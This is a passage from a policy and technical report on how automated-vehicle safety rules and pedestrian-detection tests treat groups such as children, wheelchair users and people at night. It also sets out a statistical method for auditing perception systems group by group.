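Carmakers and consumer advocates disagree about much else in the UN text, but both object that its human benchmark is hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, told NHTSA that the text doesn't define the human baseline or specify how to show that a system matches it. The Alliance wants objective measures based on driving scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the human comparison as a general concept, but it also wants objective criteria, and independent experts to check each safety case. Otherwise, it warns, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system was safe enough.

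According to GlobalAutoRegs, under draft UN guidance manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, and may choose among several approaches, none of which is presumed better. This flexibility makes sense for a new technology, but it lets a manufacturer choose a comparison that leaves out the group of pedestrians its system performs worst on.

The Alliance also objects to the flat ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop. This objection is reasonable when a child runs out from behind a van, but weaker when a careful driver would already have slowed down, as Waymo's car arguably should have done near the school in Santa Monica.

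The UN text requires manufacturers to report collisions in which somebody needs medical attention. The Alliance considers that too broad, since it might include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and prefers the thresholds in the existing US order. The broader definition would produce more cases, which matters more for small groups because they have so few that even minor injuries would be useful evidence.

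Consumer Reports asks for more detail in each report, including whether a remote worker was involved and how many miles the fleet has driven, but its list of minimum contents does not include the pedestrian's age or disability. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend the US reporting system for three years, keeping the cuts it had already made to reduce the burden on companies.

### Britain's draft principles

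Britain comes closest to a rule about groups. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the careful and competent standard and also aims to make roads safer with self-driving vehicles than without them. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide the transport secretary in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government consulted on a draft of ten principles until 9 September 2026 and expects the full system of rules to be ready by late 2027.

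Two of the principles concern groups of road users. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, among others.

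The word "disproportionate" makes Principle 6 weaker than group non-inferiority. System 1 in the invented city doubled the risk to group Y, which would surely count as disproportionate. But if a system halved the risk to group X and raised group Y's by 5%, group non-inferiority would rule it out, while under the draft principle one could argue that it was acceptable. Elsewhere in the consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, the government is stricter and says that overall improvement shouldn't make any group less safe. Adding that sentence to the principle would remove the ambiguity.

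It is also unclear who counts as a group. The government originally suggested a principle on "equalities and fairness", with cyclists and pedestrians as its examples. Those examples group people by how they travel, and a system could be safe for pedestrians on average but still endanger those who use wheelchairs. Principle 7 covers how a car behaves around disabled people, but not how their risk compares with anyone else's. The draft never mentions race or skin tone.

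The government rejected a numerical safety target because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant crash rates for some years, local crash records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to set targets for crashes, and they apply even more strongly to small groups. But a developer can measure how often its detector misses children or wheelchair users before the car carries any passengers, and the draft doesn't require that either.

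Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have instead adapted driving examiners' framework to assess the cars' behaviour, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, with a benchmark driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. These standards are well above the average human driver's. However, a test drive works best for common situations, and a car could complete a long one without meeting anybody in a wheelchair.

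Principle 10 is relevant to whether cars copy human bias. When developers use data from human drivers, the data should sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. This would exclude drivers who illegally fail to stop at a crossing, but not sober, attentive drivers who are slower to give way to some people than to others where the law leaves the choice to the driver.

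When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the general standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. In the latest round, industry respondents argued that nobody has defined a higher standard that is measurable. The government agreed, and also worried that a higher standard would delay the cars' benefits.

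Once cars are in service, the transport secretary must report every year on how well they perform against the principles. The draft would allow that report to give results by age or disability but doesn't require it.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated driving system must drive. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. He wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

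This approach is nearly the opposite of the UN's and carries a different risk. Manufacturers can't leave wheelchair users out of the evidence when the official test includes them, but passing a test that omits them is no evidence about them. Early air bags passed their crash test but killed children, which illustrates how much the choice of test subject matters.

In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a list of possible topics to the UN working group, including behavioral competencies, work zones, emergency responders and accessible design. Accessible design is presumably mostly about passengers.

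NHTSA also plans to remove requirements written for human drivers. It has proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in driverless cars and intends to change the rules on mirrors. Another proposal would remove the requirements for windscreens and visibility, which existed so that the driver could see. A robotaxi may not need a clear windscreen, but Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking* objects that the agency hasn't yet identified a substitute that would set enforceable benchmarks for what the car itself perceives.

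One substitute would be a "vision test" for cars. In a survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported requiring automated vehicles to show that they detect vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. But because human drivers see people in dark clothes so poorly at night, a car could meet this standard at night while missing many of them.

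China has moved faster, and its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and trucks that drive themselves in set conditions, including vehicles that require a human to take over when asked. These vehicles must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026).

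Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) adds that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026) mentions both an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests, so China seems to combine the UN approach with direct testing. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. None of these accounts mentions tests with particular kinds of pedestrian, though the added provisions could include them.

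### What the braking tests use

Rules for pedestrian automatic braking are much more specific, because testers can check whether the car hits a dummy. The US standard, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024 and requires the technology on all new cars and light trucks. The system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule, which also covers braking for other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

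The deadline for most manufacturers is September 2029, and small manufacturers have another year, but the deadline may slip. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month while the government reviews it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation told the court in March 2026 that it was drafting a two-year extension. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA completes that change.

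Two rating programmes also influence carmakers, though neither has the force of law. Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments and motoring clubs, gives cars star ratings for safety, and IIHS rates them in the United States. The table describes the US standard as issued in 2024 and both rating programmes as of 2025.

| Test | Pedestrian dummies | Highest test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
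| FMVSS 127 | Adult and child | About 60 km/h (37 mph) for a person crossing, 65 km/h (40 mph) for one walking along the road | Daylight, and near-darkness with dipped and full beams (adult only) |
| Euro NCAP | Adult and child | 60 km/h for a person crossing | Daylight and darkness, with street lighting in some night tests |
| IIHS | Adult and child | 25 mph (40 km/h) for a person crossing, 37 mph for one walking along the road | Daylight, and darkness with dipped and full beams (adult only) |

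The standard dummies wear a dark top and blue trousers, which makes the night tests fairly demanding. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds has to detect a crossing adult at least 25 metres away to avoid a collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 45 metres. In the experiment described earlier, the average driver noticed a dark-clothed person on the right of the road at roughly that distance, so about half would have noticed too late. A car that passes the tests could therefore do better than many human drivers for people in dark clothes at night, one of the groups those drivers protect least.

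The tests are weaker on fast roads. FMVSS 127 requires automatic braking for other vehicles at up to 90 mph but for pedestrians only up to 45 mph. The standard therefore does not require a car travelling at the limit on a 55 mph road to brake automatically for a person.

The child dummy emerges from behind parked cars, a sensible test because it combines a small body with a blocked view. The US standard and IIHS run this test only in daylight, which covers most of children's risk but leaves out the conditions in which detectors miss children most often.

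None of the standard dummies represents a pedestrian using a wheelchair, walking frame or cane. Each dummy also has one body shape and one outfit, and a company that knows these in advance can tune its system to them. Nearly half of the crashes that killed wheelchair users happened at intersections, where cars often turn. Euro NCAP tests a car turning across a pedestrian's path, but the US standard and IIHS use cars travelling straight ahead.

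International requirements for night tests are still developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on emergency braking agreed at a November 2026 meeting in Tokyo that night tests with pedestrians are a priority.

### When reflective clothing makes things worse

IIHS tested the effect of pedestrian clothing in a small study announced in January 2025. Researchers drove three 2023-model cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white or clothing with reflective material, including strips like those road workers wear.

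A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. These percentages cover every outfit, so they don't isolate the effect of reflectors, and the Honda and Mazda evidently had trouble with ordinary clothing too. But reflective clothing, which should have made the dummy easiest to see, did not help those two cars and often made their braking worse.

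Reflective strips have the opposite effect on human drivers, and helped them greatly in the closed-circuit experiment by Wood and colleagues. Clothing that makes someone more visible to people may therefore make them harder for some cars to recognise. Road workers and police officers are especially exposed because their jobs require such clothing and often put them on the road at night.

Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, and the Forester's results show that engineers can avoid it. The cause is uncertain, but bright strips may break up the outline that a detector has learned to look for. A car could do well in every standard test with a dark-clothed dummy and still fail to brake for a road worker.

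### The dispute in London

Disabled campaigners in London have raised concerns about the omission of wheelchairs. In August 2026 the city's transport authority approved a one-year trial of up to 15 automated taxis, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, with a safety driver in each. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, said that the cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, also raised concerns about whether cars recognise wheelchairs.

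Wilk's claim is plausible, but the article cites no test of it. A detector trained only on the main driving datasets, which don't label mobility aids, would have no category for a wheelchair user and might well assign the nearest one it had. The wrong label could then lead to a wrong prediction, as in Tempe. If a car labels a wheelchair user as a cyclist, it may predict that she will move along the lane when she is crossing it. Or it may still brake for her as it would for anyone else. Without tests, nobody outside the companies can know which is more likely.

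Rensa Gaunt of the disability organisation Inclusion London pointed out that many disabled passengers rely on a driver to help them find the taxi or use a ramp. She also welcomed the prospect of a taxi that can't refuse to carry a guide dog, as some drivers do. Williams argues that companies tend to answer criticism by citing benefits for disabled people, and calls this the "disability diversion". The benefits may be real, but a taxi that serves blind passengers well could still be poor at detecting a wheelchair user at a crossing.

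The London Assembly heard from campaigners and companies at a session on the risks to children, older people and disabled people. According to Open Council Network, Sarah Gates of Wayve responded by emphasising the company's rigorous testing and the rules it has to follow, including the UN regulations and the Automated Vehicles Act. That only partly answers the campaigners, because although the British draft calls for cars to be considerate around disabled people and the UN text calls for them to detect what is relevant to their driving, neither is known to require companies to show that their cars detect wheelchair users. Wayve could respond much more convincingly by publishing its own results for wheelchair users.

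Principle 7 is in effect the government's reply. Campaigners can cite it if a car performs badly, and it could influence a decision to authorise or penalise a company. How much protection it provides will depend on the evidence the transport secretary demands, and the government has yet to consult on the details of that process.

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Standard | Pedestrian groups covered |
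|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026. No. 185 could take effect at the end of January 2027 | Competent and careful human driver, no unreasonable risk | Pedestrians in general, with no known requirement for results by group |
| Britain's 2024 Act and draft principles | Consultation closed in September 2026, full system expected by late 2027 | Careful and competent human driver | Names children, older adults and disabled people, and bars a "disproportionate" rise in any group's risk, but requires no results by group |
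| US rules for automated driving systems | NHTSA is preparing tests of driving behaviour | None yet | None yet |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Qualified and attentive human driver | Other road users in general, with no known requirement for results by group |
| FMVSS 127 (US automatic braking) | Due in September 2029, possibly delayed to 2031 | Avoid hitting the dummy in set tests | Adults on foot by day and night, children on foot by day |
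| Euro NCAP | In use as a safety rating | Points for avoiding the dummy or slowing down | Adults and children on foot |
| IIHS | In use as a safety rating | Rating based on how much the car slows | Adults on foot by day and night, children on foot by day |

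## How should a perception system be audited group by group?

An auditor should choose the groups before testing, compare them under equal conditions, and publish every result with its uncertainty. Finding enough people is the hardest part. To distinguish a miss rate of 5% from one of 8%, an auditor needs about 1,055 people in each group, more than the 591 children in all four image sets that Li and colleagues used.

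A full audit has seven steps:

1. List the groups that crashes harm most, then add those that models are known to miss.
2. Work out how many people each comparison needs, and collect or stage that many cases.
3. Record the conditions of each case, including distance, light, the car's speed and anything hiding the person.
4. Compare the groups under equal conditions, and publish the unadjusted gap as well.
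5. Search for weak spots that nobody listed, and test any that turn up on new data.
6. Repeat a sample of the cases on a track with the whole car.
7. Run the tests again after each major software update, and check them against what happens on the road.

### Choosing the groups

An auditor should start with crash data when choosing which groups to test, because the data show who is dying. In the United States, these groups include people on unlit or fast roads, Black pedestrians, people aged 65 and over, and wheelchair users. The auditor should then add children, who account for few pedestrian deaths but whom detectors often miss, along with people seen from the side, people whose legs are hidden, and people in reflective clothing.

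A group also belongs on the list if nobody has tested it, as with older people.

Some combinations deserve their own tests, such as a wheelchair user crossing in front of a turning car. The auditor should write down all these comparisons before seeing any results. Otherwise a company could choose afterwards to publish only the ones that make its system look good.

### How many people does a comparison need?

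Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a detector that misses 5% of people on foot misses 8% of wheelchair users. If the two miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. Here $n$ is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055.

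| Miss rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 26% (Faster R-CNN on adults and children) | 43 |
| 24% and 44% (average of Li's eight detectors on adults and children) | 85 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,100 |

Adding more people from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with 10,000 people on foot, the auditor would need about 670 wheelchair users to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8%.

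A few dozen examples can expose a very bad system but can't show that a system is good. With 40 people in each group, an auditor would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 5% and 8%. If one group's rate were 5%, the other's would have to be about 27% for the auditor to detect the difference reliably. If a detector misses 3 of 30 wheelchair users, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. If it misses none, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

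Filming the same people for longer adds little. If an auditor films 50 wheelchair users in 20 frames each, the 1,000 images are not 1,000 independent tests, because misses tend to persist from frame to frame. For $n$ people with $m$ frames each, the number of independent images they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in any two frames of the same person. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 images are worth about 95. If it is 0.8, they are worth about 62. One solution is to count each person once, by asking whether the system found them in time to stop.

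Measuring distance can also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the distance at which a car first detects a pedestrian has a standard deviation of 6 metres. An auditor would need only 63 people in each group to detect an average difference of 3 metres, which a car covers in about a quarter of a second at 40 km/h. Each run would need a different person, because 63 runs with one wheelchair user would mostly show how the car responds to that person.

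Very large samples have the opposite problem, since even trivial gaps become statistically significant. If half of the 194,909 pedestrians in the posture study belonged to each group, a difference between 20% and 20.5% would pass the usual test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions without regard to sample size:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right)$$

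They treat posture gaps with an *h* of 0.2 or more as having a medium to high impact. The gap between miss rates of 5% and 8% has an *h* of only 0.12, although the detector misses the second group 60% more often. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a gap because its *h* is small, and should publish both miss rates with a confidence interval for the difference. With 1,055 people in each group, the interval for this 3-point gap would be about 1 to 5 points.

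### Combinations of traits

The number of images per group shrinks quickly when an auditor combines traits. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who agreed to its use for testing AI. Dividing it by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and at least half of them have nine images or fewer.

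Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Xiang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only groups of at least ten people and using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. They still found the largest disparities between groups defined by combinations of traits. But the best and worst groups varied from model to model, so the results of auditing one model don't reliably apply to another.

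With the correction for 20 comparisons, telling 5% from 8% requires about 2,000 people in each group instead of 1,055. The correction also makes real gaps easier to overlook, which is arguably the worse error in a safety audit. A reasonable compromise is to judge a few groups named in advance at the ordinary 5% significance level, and to treat every other gap as a lead to follow up with new data.

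### Which conditions to hold equal

Groups in real images rarely appear under the same conditions, so the gap an auditor finds depends on what they adjust for. Suppose a detector responds only to how tall a person is in the image, and misses people at these invented rates:

| | 15 metres away | 30 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2% | 15% |
| Children | 6% | 40% |

Suppose also that 80% of the children in the test were 15 metres away, compared with 40% of the adults, perhaps because many of the images came from school crossings. The detector would miss 12.8% of the children and 9.8% of the adults, an unadjusted gap of 3 points. If half of each group were at each distance, the gap would be 14.5 points. If the auditor compared children with adults of the same height in pixels, the gap would be zero.

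All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 14.5-point gap shows how much worse the detector is at finding a child than an adult at the same distance. The gap of zero shows that size is the cause, which is useful to an engineer. But a company that published only that figure would be explaining away a real danger, since children can't change their height. The unadjusted gap describes the people in these images, so it is most informative when the images are a fair sample of the traffic a car will meet.

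An auditor should hold constant the conditions that could be the same for both groups, such as distance, light and the car's speed. Adjusting for features that come with belonging to a group, such as a child's height, should be an extra analysis to find the cause of any gap between the groups. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so the fair comparison puts both behind the same car. Comparing a child and an adult who are each half hidden would remove part of the child's disadvantage.

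Adjustment can help explain why studies disagree. The person detectors that Xiang and colleagues tested were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but for lighter-skinned people on FACET. The accuracy of one detector, Faster R-CNN, depended on how many points on the body were visible, and it did not differ significantly between skin tones in photographs where most points were visible. This suggests that partly hidden bodies account for much of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the groups are equally safe. Leaving out partly hidden people shrinks the sample and removes the people detectors are most likely to miss.

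### What each kind of test can prove

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled road images | A detector misses more of one group in real scenes | Small groups are rare, and conditions differ between groups |
| Matched dummies on a track | A single change, such as clothing, alters how the whole car behaves | Few runs, and a dummy only resembles a person |
| Simulation | A single change alters the result across thousands of simulated cases | The result may not carry over to the road |
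| Edited images | A detector responds to the feature that was edited | The edit may have changed something else |
| Automatic search for weak spots | Where to look next | Some weak spots are due to chance |
| Monitoring after deployment | Harm in real traffic | Slow, and crash records rarely describe the pedestrian |

Labelled road images are the natural place to start, because they show real people on real streets. But they can't easily isolate the cause of a gap between groups, because the scenes differ in other ways too.

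Dummies let auditors change one thing at a time. The IIHS clothing test is a good model for an audit. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested every combination of four outfits and three levels of road lighting, with the headlights dipped. On an unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 30% before reaching a dummy in black but didn't slow at all for one wearing reflective strips. Only the clothing had changed, so it is the most likely cause of the difference.

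An auditor could use the same design with a dummy in a wheelchair, a dummy with a walking frame, and a child dummy at night. The wheelchair dummy should cross at the same speed as a walking dummy in some runs and at a typical wheelchair speed in others, because speed could affect the result as much as the chair does.

Track tests also cover the steps after detection, so they can reveal failures that an audit of the detector alone would count as successes. In one of Cruise's own tests, reported by Newsio (2023), the side mirror of a car going 28 mph hit a dummy the size of a toddler, even though the car had detected the dummy.

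### How far do simulated results carry over?

Simulation lets an auditor test situations that are too dangerous to stage with real people, as *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) notes. It can also generate many wheelchair users when a road dataset contains none. But Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, and one with unrealistic flaws creates false alarms.

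Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the most relevant test of this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated an automated car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. Then they repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy.

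The track tests confirmed 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. The smallest counts that would give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If those were the actual counts, the share of cases rated safe in simulation that would be unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. That range is too wide to certify a car, though the simulator was clearly useful for finding cases worth testing.

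*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also found that some failures appeared only in physical tests, which used a scaled-down car. In a more recent review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% reported some kind of validation or measurement. But only 61 used more than one type of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes), even though a simulator can produce realistic images and still incorrectly predict whether the car hits someone.

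Comparing groups in simulation is also difficult because a simulator may represent some groups better than others. If its wheelchairs look unlike real ones, it could create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. Simulated weather can also mislead auditors. For example, Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that adding clouds in CARLA darkened the sky but made the scene brighter. An auditor should therefore repeat some simulated cases on a track for every group, including cases that the car passed.

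### Edited images and automatic searches

A cheaper way to make matched pairs is to edit a real photograph so that only the pedestrian changes, but the editing software may change other things too. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes several earlier editing methods as unreliable for fairness tests because they produced poor images or altered unrelated features.

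An auditor can measure whether an edit changes parts of an image it was meant to leave alone. Chen and colleagues edited faces and compared how much each pair of images differed inside and outside the face. Across 480 pairs, the average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside, so the edits were mostly but not entirely confined to the face. An audit of pedestrian detection would need the same check for the whole body and the road around it.

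*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that, in general, observed data can't determine what an image would have looked like if one feature had been different, even with a diagram of what causes what. An editor who turns the adult in a photograph into a child, for example, has to decide whether the child would have been holding someone's hand or standing further from the kerb. Edited images can therefore show that a detector responds to a particular change, but not how often it will miss real children.

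An automatic search can find problems that nobody thought to list. Software labels each pedestrian by features such as clothing colour or how much of the body is hidden, then looks for combinations of features (called slices) in which the detector does badly. Some search tools instead group images using another AI model's internal representation. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) objects that the test then relies on a second model that is hard to inspect. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses only features that people can name, and allows for errors in the automatic labels.

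A search for weak slices will always find some that look weak, because it picks out the worst results. Suppose a detector misses 20% of every kind of pedestrian. If the software examines 200 slices of 50 people each, the worst slice will typically show a miss rate of about 36% by chance. Only a test on new images can distinguish such a slice from a real weakness.

### Labelling people

Small labelling errors can make a large gap between groups look much smaller. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 pedestrians are children and the rest are adults, and that the detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults. If annotators correctly label 90% of the children and 98% of the adults, they will label 27 children and about 19 adults as "child". The measured gap will be about 12 percentage points instead of 20. For a rare group, an auditor should have someone check every person labelled as belonging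 to it.

Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely on age. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.83 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But both annotators could still be wrong in the same way, for example by mistaking the same short adult for a child.

Skin tone is harder to label because it looks different under different lighting, so FACET's annotators recorded a range of tones for each person instead of a single one. An auditor should also avoid treating skin tone as a substitute for race. US death records classify people by race, so a gap by skin tone can't be matched directly to the racial gap in deaths. In Xiang's tests, groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry differed more than groups defined by only one.

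FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess them. But all of them were between 18 and 75, so the collection can't show how well detectors work on children or pedestrians over 75. The people in it are also generally closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the image than those in photographs collected from the web, which probably makes them easier to detect. Its way of collecting labels is a good model, but an audit still needs road images.

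Disability is often invisible in an image, so for an audit of detection it is more useful to label visible aids, such as a wheelchair, walking frame, cane or guide dog. Annotators then don't have to guess at a diagnosis. These labels leave out people who walk slowly or unsteadily without an aid, so the auditor should record walking speed separately.

Privacy limits what an auditor can publish. Xiang and colleagues let participants report a disability if they wished, but released only totals, so an outsider can't use FHIBE to calculate a miss rate for disabled people. They also used an image generator to paint over bystanders who hadn't consented. Doing the same to street images would erase many of the pedestrians an auditor wants to test the system on. An auditor would do better to pay volunteers to cross a closed road, keep their personal details private, and publish only the results for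 each group.

Collecting data this way is expensive but not prohibitively so. FHIBE cost about $760,000, or roughly $380 for each person in the final collection, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Filming people on a track at night would presumably cost more per person.

### Access to the real system

An outside auditor can test a research detector with public images, but not the system in a robotaxi. To test that system, the auditor needs the software version in use, the list of objects it detected at each moment, and the unedited sensor recordings.

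Cruise's case shows why an audit needs more than the company's own account. Gizmodo (2023) reported on leaked internal documents in which Cruise admitted that its cars had encountered too few children to estimate the risk to them. The company also had no precise software for classifying children. Cruise replied that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It said it had estimated the risk at one collision every 300 million miles and had improved on that since. Nobody outside the company could check that estimate. By the rule of three, confirming it from crash records alone would take about 900 million miles of driving without hitting a child.

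In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communication with some regulators, the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. NHTSA said in its initial report on its Cruise investigation that the number of relevant pedestrian incidents was unknown. According to 404 Media, one main reason was that the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by automated vehicles. An auditor who relies on the company's summaries could miss a serious event or a pattern of smaller ones.

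Audits of automated vehicles have mostly examined how companies work. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited the way it builds and manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and compared the process with an industry guide and with the international standard ISO 15026-2. Such an audit can show whether a company has a sound method for supporting its claims. In the announcement, Waymo did not mention any test of how well its cars detect different groups of pedestrians.

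An earlier review went further, with TÜV SÜD taking part in closed-course tests for Waymo's programme for police and other emergency workers. These included tests of whether the cars recognised officers' instructions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). This is a useful precedent, because an auditor who can watch a car respond to a police officer could also watch it respond to a person in a wheelchair. To be independent, the auditor would also need to choose the tests and be free to publish bad results. Waymo's announcement doesn't say whether TÜV SÜD could do either.

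### Preventing companies from training for the test

A company that knows the exact test can improve its system's score without making the system much safer. The Honda CR-V had earned IIHS's second-best rating, "advanced", for avoiding pedestrians at night, according to Carrier Management (2025). Yet it hit the dummy in most of Kidd and Spivey's test runs.

With dipped beams and no street lighting, the car didn't slow even for a dummy dressed all in black, which is close to the standard outfit, so these results aren't evidence that Honda trained for the test. The car may have earned its rating despite some failures, or the system may be sensitive to small changes. Either way, the car's good score with one outfit was a poor predictor of its performance with others.

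An auditor can publish the groups, the measurements and the range of conditions in advance while keeping the exact cases secret. Fremont and colleagues drew the pedestrian's timing at random from set ranges, such as a start between 7 and 15 seconds into the run. An auditor could do the same for clothing, body shape, type of wheelchair and position on the road. A company could then prepare for the test only by making its system work across the whole range. The auditor would also need to replace the secret images periodically, because a company that submits many versions of its software could learn which changes raise its score.

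## Which safety targets could replace human parity?

No single target fixes every problem with human parity, but a combination could fix most of them. A system would have to be much safer than human drivers on average, leave no group worse off, and pass staged tests for groups too small to show up in crash data. A system will often meet one of these targets but not another, and more data won't resolve all of these conflicts, because some are about values.

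The invented city shows how much the targets differ. For every 100 million miles that each group walks, human drivers there kill 10 pedestrians in group X and 30 in the much smaller group Y. The rates are 5 and 60 for System 1, 10 and 30 for System 2, 2 and 24 for System 3, and 8 and 8 for System 4.

| Target | Systems it allows or picks | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average parity | All four | Crash rates for all pedestrians together |
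| Group non-inferiority | 2, 3 and 4 | Each group's crashes per mile driven, with the system and with human drivers on the same streets |
| A ceiling of 10 for every group | 4 | Each group's crashes, and how far it walks |
| A ratio between groups of at most 1.25 | 4 | Each group's crashes, and how far it walks |
| Lowest total harm | 3 | Crash rates for every system on offer |
| Lowest worst-group risk | 4 | Each group's crashes and walking, for every system on offer |
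| Best that available technology allows | 3 or 4 | What other designs achieve, and what they cost |
| At least as safe as an attentive driver in test scenarios | Depends on the scenarios | A library of scenarios, and measurements of how attentive people react |

### Leaving no group worse off

Group non-inferiority has the broadest support of these targets. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* derives it from a principle of justice, and adds that cleaner air or less congestion can't make up for an increase in physical harm. Koopman and Widen also want no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, and report that Britain's law commissions made a similar recommendation. They quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Such a vehicle may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives on balance.

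The target is also more practical because it doesn't require an estimate of how far each group walks. A ceiling or a ratio cap does, and the result depends on how exposure is measured. The European expert group suggests measuring exposure in hours on the road. If group Y walks at 2 mph and group X at 3 mph, a threefold gap per mile is a twofold gap per hour.

The obvious complaint is that the baseline is too low, because System 2 passes without making anyone safer. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), ETSC, a European road safety organisation, welcomed the expert group's work but wanted a stronger stance on the baseline.

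A harder problem is that many groups are too small to measure. Suppose a group accounts for 1% of pedestrian injury crashes, and a system is twice as safe for its members as human drivers are. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven, human drivers would injure about one member of the group on average, and the system about half as many. The system would still have a 37% chance of injuring at least one, which would make its record look worse than the human one. To have roughly an 80% chance of proving that it is no more dangerous than human drivers, it would have to drive nearly 6 billion miles, the distance over which they would injure 20 members of the group.

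Andrew Miller, who contributed to the Families for Safe Streets framework, sees the same problem in its rule that a car must not be worse than human drivers in any set of operating conditions. In Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), he warns that regulators might ban a good system after one unlucky crash or dismiss a real danger as chance. He adds that the problem gets harder as cars get safer, because deaths become rarer.

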